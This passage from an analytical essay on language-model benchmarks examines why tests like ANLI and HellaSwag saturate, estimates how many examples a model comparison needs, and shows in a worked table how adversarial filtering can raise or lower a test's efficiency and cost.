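| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 |

Humanity's Last Exam and TruthfulQA, whose makers tested parts of it against GPT-3, do best. But five benchmarks picked as illustrations can't establish a pattern, and these scores are older than the 74.2%. Akhtar and colleagues write that expert-driven and adversarial design "may improve robustness to saturation", but add that age confounds the comparison. Adversarial selection was not among the six explanations they set out to test, and their main example of it, Dynabench, is not one of the 60 benchmarks. ARC-AGI, a set of expert-written abstract puzzles,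 also remained unsaturated in their data despite its age.

The two most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and the size of its test set. Saturation rose only modestly with age, from 43% of benchmarks less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend could be chance. Larger test sets were less saturated, which would support Bowman and Dahl's call for bigger ones. However, this result comes partly from how the index is calculated, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and so gets a lower index for the same gap. Keeping the test set private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks had private test sets.

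### Whether the target kept moving

ANLI was meant to last because researchers would keep adding rounds. Kiela and colleagues began a fourth round when they launched Dynabench, but most researchers still use the test set as it stood in 2019. For example, Madaan and colleagues in 2024 and Perez and colleagues in 2026 both tested their models on the third round.

The filtered sets stopped changing even sooner. Other researchers have since cleaned up HellaSwag, but nobody reruns its filter against each new generation of models. Humanity's Last Exam is closer to the original idea, because its makers planned a version they would keep updating.

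Benchmark builders stop adding rounds partly because each one costs money, and partly because a fixed test lets developers compare a new model with last year's. A published score on an old round remains useful as long as everyone else keeps using it.

Regular updates are not enough to keep a test useful either. LiveBench's makers update it to keep its questions out of training data, but its top five models still scored within 1.1 points of one another, at about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation rather than saturation, because the scores were well below the maximum but too close together to separate the models.

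### How many examples a comparison needs

Whether a test can separate two models depends on the examples that only one of them gets right. Examples that both get right, or both get wrong, add the same amount to each score. Let d be the share of examples that only one model gets right, and δ the difference between the two models' accuracy. The number of examples needed is approximately

n = 7.85 × d ÷ δ²

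This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. The formula follows from the standard error of the difference, which is about √(d ÷ n). The difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to meet both conditions (1.96 for the 5% risk plus 0.84 for the 80% chance), and 2.8 squared is roughly 7.85.

Suppose one model scores 80% and another 81%, and on 4% of the examples exactly one of them is right. Detecting the difference takes about 3,100 examples, which agrees with Bowman and Dahl's estimate of a few thousand. They then consider models that score 98% and 98.1%. The better model again makes 5% fewer errors, but they say, citing Card and colleagues, that detecting this improvement takes "two orders of magnitude more evaluation data".

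The formula gives a hundredfold increase, to about 314,000 examples, only if d stays at 4%. But the two models now make errors on 2% and 1.9% of the examples, so d can be at most 3.9%, and only if they have no errors in common. At 80% accuracy, a d of 4% meant that the models shared most of their errors.

If the models still share the same proportion of their errors at 98%, d falls to 0.4% and the test needs about 31,000 examples, ten times as many as before. The number needed is inversely proportional to the error rate, provided that the relative improvement and the overlap between the models' errors stay the same. Testing each model on a separate sample would take far more examples in both cases, and the number would increase about twelvefold.

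At about $2.13 per pair, the rate behind Bowman and Dahl's million-dollar estimate, 31,000 NLI pairs would cost about $66,000. An ordinary test that stays useful at 98% accuracy is therefore much more affordable than they suggested, which supports their own proposal, provided the labels are accurate enough for a 98% score to be meaningful.

### What filtering adds, and when it stops helping

Examples that two models both get right don't help to separate them, so discarding those examples should make a test more efficient. An adversarial filter can't do exactly that, because it removes the examples its target model gets right, including some on which the two models would differ. It also keeps many ambiguous examples.

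Suppose a pool of 10,000 examples includes 600 that are so ambiguous that each model has a 50% chance of being marked right. On the other 9,400, only model B is right on 250 and only model C is right on 150, so B leads by 100 examples. The ambiguous examples add about 300 more that only one of the two models gets right. The table compares the full pool with the examples that a moderately good target model fails and those that a very strong one fails. Both targets fail half of the ambiguous examples. The moderately good target also fails 900 of the clear ones, including half of the 400 that only one of B and C gets right. The very strong target fails only 100 clear examples, including just 24 that only one of B and C gets right (15 for B and 9 for C).

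| | Unfiltered pool | Moderate target | Very strong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples kept | 10,000 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Ambiguous examples (%) | 6 | 25 | 75 |
| Only one model is right (%) | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| B's lead (points) | 1.0 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Examples needed | 5,500 | 1,300 | 15,200 |

Each example is about four times as informative with the moderate target, so a test of the same quality can be much smaller. The strong target leaves mostly noise, so the comparison needs nearly three times as many examples as it did without a filter. Better target models therefore make adversarial selection less efficient unless people remove the ambiguous examples afterwards, as ANLI's checkers tried to do.

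Filtering an existing pool also reduces the total information, even with the moderate target. The full pool has nearly twice as many examples as the comparison needs, while the filtered set has slightly too few. Filtering is worthwhile when examples are expensive to check or run, or when people can write more examples of the same kind.

The price per example matters too. Kiela and colleagues reported prices of $0.50 to $0.64 for an ordinary NLI example and about $1.00 for one from ANLI. At those prices, the unfiltered comparison in the table would cost between $2,750 and $3,500, and the one with the moderate target $1,300. Paying twice as much for an adversarial example as for an SNLI example is worthwhile if the adversarial example is four times as informative. The comparison with the very strong target would cost at least $15,200. This figure is a minimum because examples that fool a stronger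 model cost more to find.

Noise can collect among a benchmark's hardest items, as it did in SWE-bench Verified. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that many of the tasks models failed most often had faulty tests, which rejected working solutions. A harder version built from those tasks would have had a higher proportion of faulty tests.

ANLI's first round is closer to the moderate case. It targeted neither RoBERTa nor XLNet, and RoBERTa led XLNet by 6.2 points on it, compared with 1.4 on MultiNLI. Nie and colleagues did not publish how often exactly one of the two models was right. If that happened on 8% of MultiNLI examples and 30% of ANLI examples, detecting the difference would take about 3,200 examples from MultiNLI and about 600 from ANLI.

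Madaan and colleagues got less favourable results when they trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch and tested it repeatedly during training to see how steadily its accuracy rose. They measured steadiness on a scale where 1 means that every later score was higher. ANLI's third round reached 0.67, compared with 0.77 for MultiNLI and 0.64 for SNLI, so it was not consistently better than the ordinary sets at tracking the model's improvement. But it had only 1,200 examples, while the others had about 10,000 each, so it may still have been more informative per example.

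ANLI's main weakness is selection bias, which greater sensitivity doesn't fix. Adding examples to the two rounds that writers aimed at RoBERTa would reduce sampling error but would not remove RoBERTa's disadvantage.
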